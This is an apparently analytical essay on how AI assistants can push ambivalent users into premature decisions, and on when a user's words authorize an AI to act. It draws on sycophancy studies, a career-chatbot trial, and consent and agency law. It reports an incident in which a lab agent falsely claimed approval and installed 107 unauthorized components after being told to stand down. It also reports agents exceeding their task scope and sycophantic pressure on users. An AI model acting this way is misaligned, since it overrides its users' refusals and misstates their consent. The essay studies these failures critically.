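This study is only weak evidence that AI advice has no effect compared with deciding alone. On one standard measure, the data were about 2.4 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one, which statisticians do not regard as strong support. The results are also consistent with a true reduction of several pounds.

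### Chatbots built for motivational interviewing

Some developers have built chatbots that draw out change talk on purpose. Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, tested one with 106 smokers, most of whom doubted that they could quit. Experienced MI clinicians helped write its instructions, including one to hold off on planning until the smoker voiced less sustain talk. A week after a single conversation, the smokers' confidence that they could quit had risen from 2.8 to 4.5 on a 0-to-10 scale. They rated the importance of quitting half a point higher, but their readiness to quit did not change by a statistically significant amount.

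The study had no control group, and the researchers had selected people mainly for their low confidence. Some of the smokers' confidence scores would probably have risen anyway, because people who score unusually low once tend to score closer to average the next time. The smokers felt more able to quit but did not become detectably more ready to, although 59% of their relevant remarks were change talk. An assistant that judged them by how they talked might have thought they were more ready to quit than they were.

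The instruction to wait for less sustain talk is sensible, and Maya's assistant had no similar instruction. But waiting works only if the chatbot keeps giving people room to object. Maya stopped objecting after the assistant stopped responding to her objections, so an assistant following that rule could have mistaken the effect of its own one-sidedness for a sign that she was ready to plan.

*Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (2026) describes a chatbot called Aimi that uses separate steps to judge whether the conversation is ready for the next stage of MI, plan a response, and write it. If the user starts to doubt her goal while planning and shows interest in a different one, Aimi goes back to drawing out her motives. Like a human MI counselor, it reinforces change talk but not sustain talk.

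Eighteen adults each talked with Aimi, a newly trained human coach and an older kind of chatbot that followed a script. Change talk made up 91% of a typical participant's relevant remarks with Aimi, 73% with the human coach and 67% with the scripted chatbot. Their ratings of the sessions, including how motivated they felt, did not differ significantly.

The comparison is exploratory, since it had 18 participants and a single expert coded the transcripts. But the participants were playing someone who did not exercise, and two-thirds of them already met the guidelines for physical activity, yet their transcripts were full of apparent motivation to change. A chatbot can therefore get people to talk as if they were resolving to change when they are not. It doesn't follow that Aimi would create commitments in people with a real decision to make, since nobody in the study had one.

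### What might reconcile the findings

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Conlon and Schwardmann conflict less than they seem to. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic model with a non-sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that people stayed closer to their initial leaning when they used a more sycophantic chatbot than when they used the ordinary one. But their experiment included people who decided without any chatbot, and users of the ordinary chatbot ended up less entrenched than those people. So sycophancy can do harm even when the conversation as a whole does some good.

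The AI's instructions matter too. Maier and colleagues' adviser had no goal beyond discussing the donation, and it suggested £37 on average, compared with £36 for the human advisers. The same model gave all £97 to charity all 20 times the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, but in conversation it adapted to the person it was advising. By contrast, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI systems whose task was to persuade raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did. Both studies concerned gifts to charity, so the subject alone can't explain the different results.

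Maya's assistant was more like Maier's adviser, so it is less likely to have pushed her strongly toward resigning. But an adviser that adapts to its user needs some idea of what she wants. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants stated a leaning at the start, whereas Maya was torn. An agreeable assistant might have picked up whichever side she described more vividly in her first few messages and kept agreeing with it all evening. This is a guess, but an experiment could test it by varying which side ambivalent people describe first.

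The type of decision may also matter, although Conlon and Schwardmann found no detectable difference between moral and nonmoral tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer. In all their tasks, the chatbot could know nearly everything relevant about the situation, so it could point out what the person had missed. But Maya is the assistant's only source of information about her team, so if it stops asking about them, it can't remind her of them. In Cheng's experiment, the model was also given only one side of each conflict.

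The effect of stakes is harder to assess because the experiments that measured real choices mostly involved a few dollars, a petition or a share of a lottery prize. People deciding whether to resign might think harder and be more difficult to sway, or they might be anxious and tired and rely on the assistant more. Luettgau and colleagues found no sign that people followed high-stakes advice less often, but the study used self-reports and could not randomly assign how serious people's problems were.

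A three-minute chat also doesn't show what months of conversations would do. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found that, compared with a neutral chatbot, a sycophantic one made people more inclined to take their problems to AI relative to friends and family. The shift seemed to come from feeling understood rather than more certain. It was small, but a user like Maya could gradually lose touch with the people most likely to ask what she would miss about her job.

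The clearest lesson is that talking with an AI can make people more confident. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot made people 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations more certain that they had chosen well, while drawing them away from their initial leanings. The more sycophantic version raised their certainty further but seems to have improved their accuracy less. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to work out a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. An ordinary GPT model, which tended to give them examples that fit their guesses, made them more confident and less likely to find the rule.

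Confidence rose in both experiments, whether or not the AI had helped. If Maya sounds surer at eleven o'clock than she did at eight, it may be because she has thought her decision through, or only because she has spent three hours discussing it with a chatbot.

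## What happens when an AI keeps asking for a decision

Even if Maya's assistant had asked about both sides of her choice all evening, so that her wish to leave was entirely her own, it could still have got her to decide too soon. A premature commitment is one the user makes to an option she favors before she has finished deciding. Maya might lean toward resigning for good reasons and still plan to ask whether her hospital would let her work part-time while she retrains. If the assistant sends her resignation letter before she asks, she loses the chance to learn something that could have changed her mind.

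The outcome doesn't show whether a commitment was premature, because a premature one can still turn out well. Maya might have asked about part-time work, heard no, and resigned two weeks later anyway. Her commitment was premature if she would still have been deciding had the assistant let her.

An assistant can lead a user to decide early just by asking for an answer again. A decision demand is a turn in which the assistant asks the user to settle on one option. Maya got two in a row.

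### Moving to a plan too early

MI counselors have to judge when a client is ready to stop talking about why to change and start planning how. Many find this hard, according to *Action Reflections* (Resnicow, McMaster and Rollnick, 2012). In their textbooks, Miller and Rollnick compare this point to the moment when a customer has privately decided to buy and the salesperson moves to close the sale. But a salesperson who moves too early may still get the sale, while a client whose counselor moves too early usually doesn't follow the plan. An assistant that can send the letter itself is more like the salesperson, because it can complete the action even if the user isn't ready.

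Miller and Rollnick warn counselors not to assume that the rest is easy once a client shows signs of being ready. Most people don't decide to change suddenly and for good. They often take the first steps while still ambivalent, and some turn back after they seem well on their way.

They advise summarizing the plan and asking the client whether it is what she wants to do. If she answers "I guess so" or "I'll think about it," the counselor should treat that as low commitment and go back to exploring her reluctance. If she isn't ready, the counselor shouldn't press her. They suggest telling her that the decision is too important to rush and that she can go home and think about it. Even at the next meeting, the counselor should ask what she is thinking now rather than "Have you decided yet?"

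UNC School of Medicine (2025) advises clinicians to ask a client whether she is ready to plan, because the counselor may have misjudged her readiness and the question lets her set the pace. Maya's assistant instead treated her as ready by asking her to choose between staying and leaving. It could have asked, "Are you ready to talk about how you'd do this?", which would have let her say no.

Counselors can also wait too long. Miller and Rollnick think a client who sees a need to change but doesn't begin may start explaining the problem away, because the discomfort is too hard to bear. That risk is a good reason to help a heavy drinker act while he is willing. It applies less to Maya, who may have no problem to explain away if she decides to stay in nursing.

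### A career program in two formats

This advice comes mostly from clinical experience. Serena Soh and colleagues ran a randomized trial in 2025 that provides some evidence of what happens when an AI agent presses people to decide. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) analyzed all the conversations from the trial. The four researchers who ran the trial also worked on the analysis, so the analysis is not independent. But few chatbot trials have looked closely at what the chatbot said.

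The trial tested a four-day program to help young adults reflect on their careers. On the first day, participants chose a career goal. On the second, they picked an obstacle and a strategy for dealing with it, and on the third they turned the strategy into three steps with dates. On the last day, they imagined their future selves and the people who would support them.

Soh and colleagues randomly assigned people to do this either in conversation with an agent built on GPT-4o or by answering nearly identical questions in an online journal. Participants filled in surveys before the program, on each day of it, just afterward and a month later. The researchers ran the trial first with 165 college students and then, after rewriting the agent's instructions, with a national US sample of 277 people, 224 of whom completed it. In the second study, people in both groups wrote about 1,400 words each,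 so neither group did more of the exercise.

The daily surveys showed people benefiting from both formats. But by the end of the second study, the agent's users had explored their options in less depth than the journalers, felt less committed to their career plans and identified with them less. They also had more doubts about their careers and a weaker sense that their lives had purpose and meaning.

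These differences were small. On a standardized scale where 0 means no difference, they ranged from .04 for career doubt to .08 for depth of exploration and for purpose and meaning. The agent's users also scored slightly higher on career flexibility, and a month later they were exploring a wider range of careers (.13). That might help someone who had settled on the wrong career. But the program was meant to help people explore and then commit, and the agent's users ended up less committed than people who had typed their answers into a form.

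### Coding the conversations

Nepal and colleagues had 17,930 turns from 185 people who used the agent. The researchers coded each of the agent's turns for nine moves, including praise, advice and decision demands. Whenever a participant took a position on their career, the researchers rated how certain the participant sounded, from 1 to 5. "Maybe something with art, I really don't know" is a 1, "I guess accounting, if the classes go okay" is a 3, and "I'm going to apply to the nursing program in January" is a 5.

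Two people separately coded the same 200 turns. They agreed well on which turns were decision demands (a kappa of .80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), and 99% of their certainty ratings were within a point of each other. The researchers then tested four AI models against the human codes and labeled every turn with models that matched those codes about as well as the two people had matched each other. The model chosen to rate certainty differed from the human average by about a third of a point. That error is large for a single message but matters less for averages over hundreds of turns, unless the model consistently rates some kinds of message too high or too low.

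A participant who merely repeated the agent's words could have sounded more certain than she was. Nepal and colleagues checked for this in the second study and found that only two of 6,491 turns shared more than a fifth of their wording with the agent's previous message. This rules out copying, but someone can be led to a conclusion and still put it in her own words.

### When people didn't choose

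In the second study, the agent asked each person to make a decision about ten times over the four days. The researchers had built these decision points into the activities, and the agent was following its script.

Participants answered 1,145 of these demands, and 15.3% of the answers were not decisions. Some people said they didn't know, and others combined the options instead of picking one. The agent almost always asked again.

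Nepal and colleagues paraphrase one such exchange. The agent asked a participant who wanted a better-paying job whether reaching out for advice or applying broadly would work better. The participant wanted to do both. The agent said that made sense, but asked which one the participant would realistically try first. The participant answered, "I guess reaching out first, maybe next week," and the researchers rated that answer a 3 for certainty.

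After the agent asked again, 55% of these exchanges ended in a commitment. These commitments had an average certainty rating of 3.82, the lowest of any kind in the data. Another one in nine exchanges ended with the participant describing obstacles or frustration.

Decision demands did not generally produce weak commitments. Commitment averaged 4.31 when the agent asked for a decision and 4.35 when people volunteered one, and people rarely took a decision back. If Maya had answered the first question with a clear "I'm leaving," the assistant's having asked would have been no reason to doubt her.

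The low certainty after repeated demands has two possible explanations. Being asked again may lead people to give an answer they don't fully hold. Or the people who didn't choose the first time may already have been less decided, and would have given weak answers however the agent behaved. Nepal and colleagues write that a second request produced weaker commitments than waiting did, but the agent hardly ever waited, so they had almost nothing to compare it with. Fewer than 100 commitments followed a repeated demand, so the 3.82 is also less precise than you might expect from the size of the study.

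Asking again can be reasonable when the user is only choosing what to do first. Someone can get advice this week and send out applications the next without giving up either. But if Maya resigned from the hospital, she would probably lose the chance to work there part-time.

About 45% of the agent's decision demands also included praise, often for one of the options on offer. It praised people slightly more often overall, in 52% of its turns, even though its instructions told it not to be overly agreeable. Still, telling someone that her idea is a solid plan while asking her to choose makes it a little harder for her to choose something else. Praise was most frequent, at 67%, just after a participant had committed to something.

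But people whose agent praised them more did no worse than others on any outcome. People who began with more doubt got more praise, and after adjusting for that initial doubt, the researchers detected no link between praise and later doubt. Everyone got at least some praise, so the study can't show what would have happened without it.

### Demands and doubt

Among the 107 people with complete data in the second study, those who received more decision demands finished with more doubt about their career plans (β = .25, 95% CI .14 to .36). Someone who received one standard deviation more demands than average ended up about a quarter of a standard deviation more doubtful than expected from their initial doubt, age and gender.

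Nepal and colleagues tested 32 such links between the agent's or the participant's behavior and later outcomes. One or two would probably have looked significant by chance, but this one remained clearly significant after they corrected for that. It also held when they accounted for how many sessions people completed and how much they wrote, but it fell to .13 when they left out the planning day, which had the most demands.

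However, the agent repeated its demands when people hesitated, rather than at random. An undecided person would therefore receive more demands and might also end up with more doubts, even if the demands had no effect on her. Adjusting for doubt at the start helps, but people who start with the same amount of doubt can still differ in how hard they find it to choose.

If indecision explained the whole link, repeated demands should be closely tied to doubt, because those are the demands that indecision causes. Nepal and colleagues found only a weak association (.12), which was not statistically significant. This is slight evidence against the indecision explanation, and equally against the idea that being asked twice causes the harm. Most people had only one or two repeated demands, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

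Other results also weaken the case that pressure causes doubt. In the first study, the association was .10 and not significant, though only 51 people had the necessary data and the agent made fewer than half as many demands of each. In the second, nothing about the conversations predicted how people were doing a month later, and the number of demands on a given day did not predict how they felt that evening. The researchers had also predicted that people who received more demands would still be considering more careers and have more trouble with conflicting advice, but neither prediction held up.

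Nepal and colleagues call decision pressure the best-supported explanation in their data, not a proven cause. That seems fair for the doubt result, but they have no comparable explanation for the other differences between the agent's users and the journalers. The journal also asked people to make decisions, but it accepted whatever they wrote and moved on. People tend to treat talking machines as people, so the agent's question may have been harder to leave unanswered. If so, having to answer to someone could matter as much as how often the agent asked.

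An experiment could settle much of this by randomly assigning an agent to ask once or to keep asking. The study is also worth repeating with newer models, since GPT-4o was already old when the analysis appeared and its successors may press people less, or do so more skillfully. But the choice of model doesn't affect the journalers' results or the difficulty of turning down something that seems to be waiting for a reply.

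### Firm words at the end of a chat

The most important finding for Maya is that people sounded more certain, on average, at the end of a session with the agent than at the start. Average certainty was 4.11 in participants' first messages and 4.32 in their last. It rose in 36% of sessions and fell in 24%. Nepal and colleagues had expected the conversations to leave people sounding unsure, because the trial had found more tentative language among the agent's users and their own early analysis had suggested the same.

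In the surveys, the agent's users finished with slightly more doubt than people who had written in a journal, although the conversations alone would have suggested that the agent was helping them settle on a career. The users might have become more certain than they were at the start and still ended up less certain than the journalers, so the rise in their certainty didn't show how the two formats compared.

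How certain people sounded on average over the four days also didn't predict later doubt; the association was −.03, which is practically zero. Most people sounded fairly certain, averaging 4 out of 5, so there was little variation to learn from. People who spent more of their turns committing to things reported slightly less doubt, but that association was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

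In therapy, by contrast, strength of commitment toward the end of a session was the best predictor of abstinence in the study of drug users that Miller and Rose describe. The results may differ partly because the conversations had different purposes. The agent was supposed to get people to settle on a goal or plan, so firm words at the end of a session may show little more than that they had finished the exercise. The outcomes also differed, because the therapy researchers measured what people did, while Soh and colleagues measured how people felt about their plans.

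For some participants, the change was probably real. One wrote that the agent had made them question their goals more deeply, which "made me realize I really would like to stick to them." Another said it would have been useful to think about other jobs, but "for this study I had to choose one direction," which is very close to a premature commitment. Both might have ended their last conversation with equally definite plans, and an assistant reading the transcripts would have struggled to tell which participant was still deciding.

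Firm wording at the end of a chat is weak evidence that a person has made up her mind. People who have decided do tend to say so plainly, but an assistant that has spent an hour moving someone toward a decision should expect her to sound decided whether or not she is.

### Maya's second answer

Maya's assistant asked her to choose between staying and leaving, and she answered, "Maybe both, part-time." In Nepal and colleagues' terms, she had combined the options. Her answer suggested she wanted to keep some of her income and perhaps her team while working fewer night shifts. The assistant could have asked how many hours she had in mind or whether the hospital allows part-time work. Instead, it repeated its question, which implied that part-time work wasn't one of the choices.

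She then wrote, "Okay, I guess I should just do it." She may have briefly considered part-time work and realized she really wanted to leave. She may have assumed part-time work wasn't possible because the assistant ignored it. Or she may have wanted the questions to stop. She has decided only in the first case, and even then it would help to know what changed her mind, since nothing had happened between her two answers except that the assistant asked again.

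Her wording resembles the trial's example of a 3, which also begins with "I guess," but the assistant treated what she said as the end of the discussion.

The trial's numbers can't show which explanation is true of Maya. Many of the people the agent asked twice gave fairly firm answers, and some had surely decided. But her second answer deserves less weight than if she had given it the first time, and her first answer, which was her own idea, deserves more weight than it got.

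Nepal and colleagues suggest some simple rules for agents like this one. An agent should ask for a decision once and accept "both," "I'm not sure" or "later" as an answer. It shouldn't praise an option in the same turn that it asks the person to choose, and it should wait until a written summary at the end to pull the choices together. They haven't tested whether these rules reduce doubt, but a developer could easily check from transcripts whether an agent follows them.

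The first rule would have helped Maya most. The discussion would have ended that evening with "maybe both, part-time," and she would have gone to bed undecided, with something to ask her manager about in the morning.

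## The difference between deciding and authorizing

Suppose Maya did ask her manager about part-time work, heard no, thought it over for a week and decided to resign. Nobody pushed her, she sees the reasons on both sides, and she considers the question settled. The first four steps of the inference now hold. The fifth, that deciding amounts to asking the assistant to act, still doesn't follow, because she may have decided to resign without thinking about what the assistant should do with her email.

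### Four things Maya could mean

"I should resign" is a judgment about what would be best, and a user could believe it for years without acting on it. "I'm going to resign" expresses an intention, which settles what she will do but not who will send the resignation letter, or when. "Write the letter" is a request for a text that she can read, change or delete. "Send it now" authorizes the assistant to take a particular action at a particular time.

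MI's measures of commitment cover only the first two. A counselor listens for the move from "I should" to "I will" but doesn't need to listen for "do it for me," because the client will be the one acting. So even very strong commitment language may contain no instruction. A user who says "I swear I'm resigning on Monday" hasn't asked the assistant to do anything, whereas a user who says "Ugh, fine, send it" has told it to act, despite sounding half-hearted.

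Context can turn a decision into an authorization. If the assistant had written, "Tell me when you've decided and I'll send the letter," and Maya had agreed, then "I've decided" would be an authorization. But she had made no such arrangement when she wrote, "Okay, I guess I should just do it." Her words are closest to a judgment, and she is describing something she would do herself.

### Whether consent is a state of mind

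Sending the letter means using Maya's account and name, so the assistant needs at least her consent. Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, contrasts two views of what consent involves. On the Mental View, consent is entirely an attitude. Heidi Hurd takes it to be an intention that the other person do the act, while Larry Alexander takes it to be an intention to give up any complaint about the act. On the Behavioral View, a person has to show consent outwardly. Some versions treat the behavior as enough, and others also require the attitude. Dougherty defends a version on which high-stakes consent requires communication.

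Step 5 fails even on the Mental View, because the attitude Hurd and Alexander describe would have to be about the assistant sending the letter, and a decision to leave nursing is not about that.

The views give different answers when a person's words don't match what they have in mind. Maya might silently hope that the assistant will send the letter so she doesn't have to. Or she might type "send it" believing that the assistant will send the draft to her own inbox.

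| View | She wants it sent but hasn't said so | She types "send it" but doesn't want it sent |
|---|---|---|
| Consent is an attitude | Consent | No consent |
| Consent is behavior | No consent | Consent, if her words clearly covered sending it to her manager |
| Consent takes both | No consent | No consent |

In the last column, an assistant that had no way of knowing about her mistake might be blameless even if she had not consented.

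Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, agree with Dougherty that a person must communicate a promise to make one, but hold that a person can consent without communicating it. Alexander compares consent to abandoning property. Jane is tired of her lawn mower and leaves it in the driveway, intending never to claim it again. Jim takes it, thinking it is still hers. Alexander concludes that Jim has attempted theft but has not stolen anything, because Jane had already given up the mower by deciding not to reclaim it.

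Dougherty replies with the case of Harriet, who learns that she left her scarf at Ian's party and privately decides that it isn't worth fetching. Later she changes her mind and asks for it back. The scarf still seems to be hers, but it wouldn't be if her private decision had been enough to abandon it. Dougherty concludes that people are free to change their minds until they indicate what they have decided.

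A defender of the Mental View could answer that the scarf case is only about abandonment, which is final, and that consent can end as silently as it began. That is a fair point about consent in general, but once the assistant acts on Maya's consent, the result may be as final as abandonment. If a silent decision were enough to authorize the assistant, it could correctly guess what Maya decided at 10:40 and send the letter at 10:41. She could then no longer reconsider at 10:42, even though she had never told anyone to send it.

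Alexander and his coauthors also object that if consent requires communication, someone who correctly senses another person's willingness and acts on it is as culpable as someone who knowingly acts against her will. Dougherty answers that both act wrongly but the second does something much worse. Similarly, an assistant that sent a letter Maya secretly wanted sent would seem to wrong her less than one that sent a letter she had refused to send.

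An assistant doesn't need to settle this dispute, because it can't observe Maya's attitude and has to rely on what she communicates. Even Alexander and colleagues accept that a person is culpable for going ahead despite seeing a significant risk that the other person doesn't consent. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Why Communication Is Needed for Consent* (2016) similarly argues that campus rules requiring clear, outward agreement to sex match what morality already requires if consent requires communication, and are a cautious safeguard if consent is an attitude. Either argument could support a rule that an assistant needs a clear "send it" before it resigns on someone's behalf.

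In a talk about sexual consent, Stubbs proposes that a person reasonably believes another consents when he is justified in thinking she would say yes if he asked here and now. Maya's assistant can easily ask her, so it has little excuse for acting on a guess about her answer.

### What a yes covers

A user can clearly say yes without specifying what they are authorizing. Suppose the assistant has drafted two messages for Maya, one resigning and one asking about part-time work, and she types "Okay, send it." She has agreed to send a message, but the assistant can't tell from her words which one.

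Dougherty's book *The Scope of Consent* has a principle for such cases. As Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, sets it out, consent covers an action only if three conditions hold:

1. The person has consented and has not withdrawn it.
2. The available evidence sufficiently supports the interpretation that she means her consent to cover this action.
3. The evidence would still support that interpretation after the other person had checked as carefully as he should.

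By this principle, "Okay, send it" doesn't cover the resignation, even if she had that message in mind. Ichikawa finds this strange. Suppose a man asks to use a friend's backyard and she nods and answers, but a passing train drowns out her words. Ichikawa thinks that she has consented and that he has a separate duty to make sure. If he goes ahead without checking, he treats her rights carelessly but doesn't violate them.

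Both philosophers would have the assistant ask Maya which message she means. They would disagree only about a case where it didn't ask and happened to choose the right one. It would have acted without her consent on Dougherty's principle, and with her consent but recklessly on Ichikawa's view.

Authorization for a task also covers the smaller steps it requires. In US law, a person's agent may do what that person's instructions designate or imply, along with whatever is necessary or incidental to that person's objectives. In Open Casebook's example, a request to repair a car's brakes covers picking up the right tool, but surely not opening a laboratory to develop new braking technology. Likewise, Maya's instruction to "send my resignation" covers looking up her manager's address but not canceling her health insurance, even if she will have to change it once she leaves.

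### How long a yes lasts

In *Fickle Consent*, Dougherty asks why people can take back consent but not a promise. In one example, Alfred has long wanted an earring and arranges for a friend to pierce his ear. On the morning of the piercing, he loses his nerve. The friend knows that Alfred always regrets backing out and will later say that the piercing would have been fine. Piercing his ear would still be wrong, because his present refusal outweighs his earlier consent.

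Dougherty argues that this rule serves people better than one that held them to their first answer, because people learn things and reconsider, and they need to be able to correct a mistake before someone acts on it. The rule is also easier to follow, because asking a person what she wants now is more reliable than remembering what she said and on what conditions. This argument from memory is weaker for an AI assistant, which may have Maya's exact words from last Tuesday, though even those words don't show what she wants now.

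The rule has an exception for people who aren't in a suitable state of mind when they withdraw consent, and it isn't obvious who counts. Dougherty discusses Andy Egan's variation on the Sirens story, in which Odysseus asks his sailors to tie him to the mast and not to release him. The song changes what he wants without driving him mad, and he calmly and rationally asks them to untie him. Dougherty thinks they should, but in a show of hands at a philosophy conference, 27 people thought it was permissible to keep him tied up and 10 disagreed.

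Maya might do something similar by writing at eight o'clock, "Don't send anything tonight, whatever I say later." If she writes "Send it" at eleven, the philosophers' disagreement matters less than it does for Odysseus, because an assistant that waits until morning doesn't stop her from sending the letter herself. And if the assistant changed her mind by asking one-sided questions, it caused the change as the Sirens did, which is a good reason for it not to rely on her later message.

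### The legal test of authority

Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law excerpted in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent is a person who acts for someone else, called the principal. An agent has actual authority if, when she acts, she reasonably believes that the principal wants her to take that action. This belief must rest on the principal's "manifestations" to her, meaning what the principal has communicated through words or conduct.

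The law applies to AI assistants only by analogy. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency law, states that a computer program cannot be an agent. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that AI agents can't fulfill an agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience, and that liability can't deter them. These are reasons for an AI to require clearer instructions from Maya than a human agent would, since a human who oversteps may be held personally liable.

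The test is useful because it requires the assistant to have grounds for believing that Maya wants it to send the letter, not just that she wants to have resigned. Open Casebook's *Actual Authority* tells students to check whether the agent's belief is reasonable and whether it is based on the principal's manifestations. The assistant would fail the second check if it relied on its own summary of what she wanted. For example, if it wrote, "So you'd like me to send this," and she didn't reply, its only evidence would be her silence.

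It is harder to say what counts as reasonable when the agent helped produce the communication it relies on. A literary agent might spend three hours telling an author why she should accept a publisher's offer, until the author sighs, "I guess I should take it." A reasonable agent would consider those three hours before treating the sigh as an instruction to sign. Maya's assistant has the whole conversation, including the question it repeated when she suggested part-time work, so a reasonable reading of her last message has to take that history into account. The same words would be better evidence if she had opened the conversation with them.

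But suppose the literary agent asks, "Do you want me to accept it today?" and the author clearly says yes. The agent now has good reason to believe that the author wants her to accept, even if the agent's three-hour pitch created that wish. The test of actual authority concerns what the principal wants, regardless of how she came to want it. It therefore applies to step 5 but mostly doesn't address step 4, whether the decision is the author's own.

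Another rule in the Restatement comes closer to step 4. An agent who wants to do something otherwise disloyal, such as representing the other side in a deal, needs the principal's consent. To get it, the agent must act in good faith, deal fairly and disclose the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. The rule covers conflicts of interest, and Maya's assistant has no obvious one, but the idea behind it applies by analogy, as a moral argument rather than a legal requirement. If the assistant has brought up only one side all evening, Maya should know that before the assistant relies on her yes, because it could reasonably affect how much she trusts her own conclusion.

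Under the Restatement, a principal can revoke authority at any time by telling the agent, and the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it. Authority also ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree. Suppose Maya writes on Sunday, "Send it at nine tomorrow," and an email from her manager arrives overnight offering her day shifts. An assistant that can read her mailbox has reason to doubt that Sunday's instruction still stands.

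A principal can be bound by an act she never authorized, because the law protects outsiders who reasonably rely on the appearance of authority. Maya's manager would see a resignation from her usual address and have no reason to doubt it.

### A researcher says "continué"

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an AI agent that took an ambiguous word as permission. The agent handled daily operations at a university laboratory and recommended installing a new software tool immediately. A second AI agent, which reviewed its work, objected that nobody had examined the tool's security or shown a need for it. The lead researcher agreed to hold off. The reviewing agent then told the first agent to "stand down," and the first agent acknowledged the message.

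Six hours later, the researcher forwarded a social media thread about the same tool, only to discuss it. He asked the agent for any insights from the day, and it described the tool as the answer to a problem with the lab's setup. He replied "Continué," by which he meant "keep talking," as he often did when mixing Spanish and English. The agent answered, "with your approval, I will proceed to install," and began installing in the same turn.

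It added 107 unauthorized components and overwrote the registry of its existing skills, so none of the 17 original skills were listed. The researcher noticed about twelve minutes after the exchange began and told it to stop. The reviewing agent found part of the damage the next day, and a forensic review found the rest days later.

Cuadros and Maiga call "continué" "genuinely ambiguous" in its context. But much of the ambiguity came from the agent, because the word could sound like approval only after the agent had started promoting the tool. Similarly, Maya said "I guess I should just do it" after the assistant had asked her to choose between two options and drafted the letter for one of them. The agent also said it had approval when it could have asked for it, and left the researcher no time to object.

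The earlier refusal should have settled the matter. The user had named the tool and told the agent not to install it, while "continué" didn't refer to anything specific. A vague remark shouldn't cancel a specific refusal, even if it might have been enough on its own. If Maya had written "Don't email my manager" at eight o'clock and "I guess I should just do it" at eleven, the second message would not lift the first instruction.

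This is a single case, and the setup made trouble likely. The agent had broad access to the computer, its instructions told it both to ask first and to be resourceful before asking, and no policy covered installing software. Cuadros built the system and took part in the incident, although he and Maiga base their factual claims mainly on system logs. The case can't show how often agents make this mistake, or whether the forwarded thread caused it.

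### Permission in everyday use

People who work with AI agents every day also find that an agent's permissions can allow more than the user intends. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too, which its permissions allowed. Similarly, Maya enabled her assistant to send messages by connecting her mailbox, but she did not ask it to send this email. Of the practitioners who answered the questions about permission, 59% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information.

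A refusal can be just as unclear. Another interviewee turned down several of an agent's requests while fixing a program. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues want tools to distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. Maya, for example, would be appalled if she told her assistant not to email her manager and it submitted her resignation through the hospital's staff website instead.

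Clicking "approve" doesn't always express a wish either. A third of the practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and a fifth said they approved requests by default. Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overreached. If consent requires both an attitude and behavior, some of those approvals were probably not consent. The interviews and survey rely on volunteers' accounts of their own habits, and approving the fortieth file change of the day differs from resigning once. But an assistant that asked Maya to approve every small step could lead her to approve a major one without reading it.

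The problem grows when one instruction leads to many actions. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026) reports on a workshop where 30 experts discussed, among other things, why consent given once works poorly for such tasks. In one example, an agent shares a user's address with a restaurant, fails to get a table and tries somewhere else, but the first restaurant still has the address. If several agents are working together and the user withdraws consent halfway through, some may carry on because they haven't been told. The paper argues that asking for consent at every step isn't a good solution, since cookie banners have shown that people stop paying attention to repeated requests.

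Suppose Maya writes, "Okay, handle my resignation." The assistant emails her resignation to her manager, pays a deposit on a course and asks another company's agent to find her a cheaper apartment. If she changes her mind ten minutes later, she can stop the apartment search, but that won't unsend the email or refund the deposit. The assistant treated her one instruction as covering three decisions, and she may have been thinking about only the first.

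Spoken instructions leave even less room for correction. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) describes systems that start interpreting and responding to a request before the speaker has finished. It uses the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which a provisional interpretation becomes a stored fact, a plan or an executable request. If Maya says, "Send it to Dana... no, wait, let me read it again," an assistant can safely look up Dana's address as soon as it hears the name, but it can't safely send the letter. The paper also treats authorization as separate from interpretation, so a system that has understood every word still has to establish whether it may act.

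### Deciding without authorizing, and the reverse

A user who has resolved her ambivalence about an action has not necessarily authorized an AI to take it. Even if Maya is certain she wants to resign, she might want to tell her manager in person because they have worked together for nine years. She might be waiting for a bonus that arrives in March, want to write the letter herself, or find it insulting to have an AI resign for her. If the assistant sent the letter without her permission, it would wrong her even though she had decided to resign.

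People often authorize things without resolving their ambivalence about them. A patient can be frightened of an operation, half want to refuse it, and still give consent that her surgeon may act on. Dougherty lists the usual conditions for valid consent as being suitably informed, competent and free from duress, and a person can meet all of them while still feeling torn. If Maya writes, "I'm still not sure about this, but send the letter to my manager now," she has authorized the assistant to send it, though whether it should first offer to wait is a separate question.

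Requiring people to resolve their ambivalence first would also let the assistant judge whether Maya's state of mind was good enough for her instructions to count. The assistant shouldn't have that power, and its evidence about her state of mind is poor.

People don't always say separately that they have decided and that they want an assistant to act. Someone who is choosing a restaurant with an assistant and writes, "I think the Thai place," would be annoyed to find later that it hadn't booked a table. Stating a preference is a normal way to ask for a reservation, and a mistake does little harm. Resigning from a job has no such convention. In *Affirmative Consent and Due Diligence*, Dougherty describes Alexander Guerrero's view that because sexual consent is so important, a person needs a good deal of evidence of it before acting. By the same reasoning, an assistant can book a table on a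 hint but needs clearer evidence before sending a resignation.

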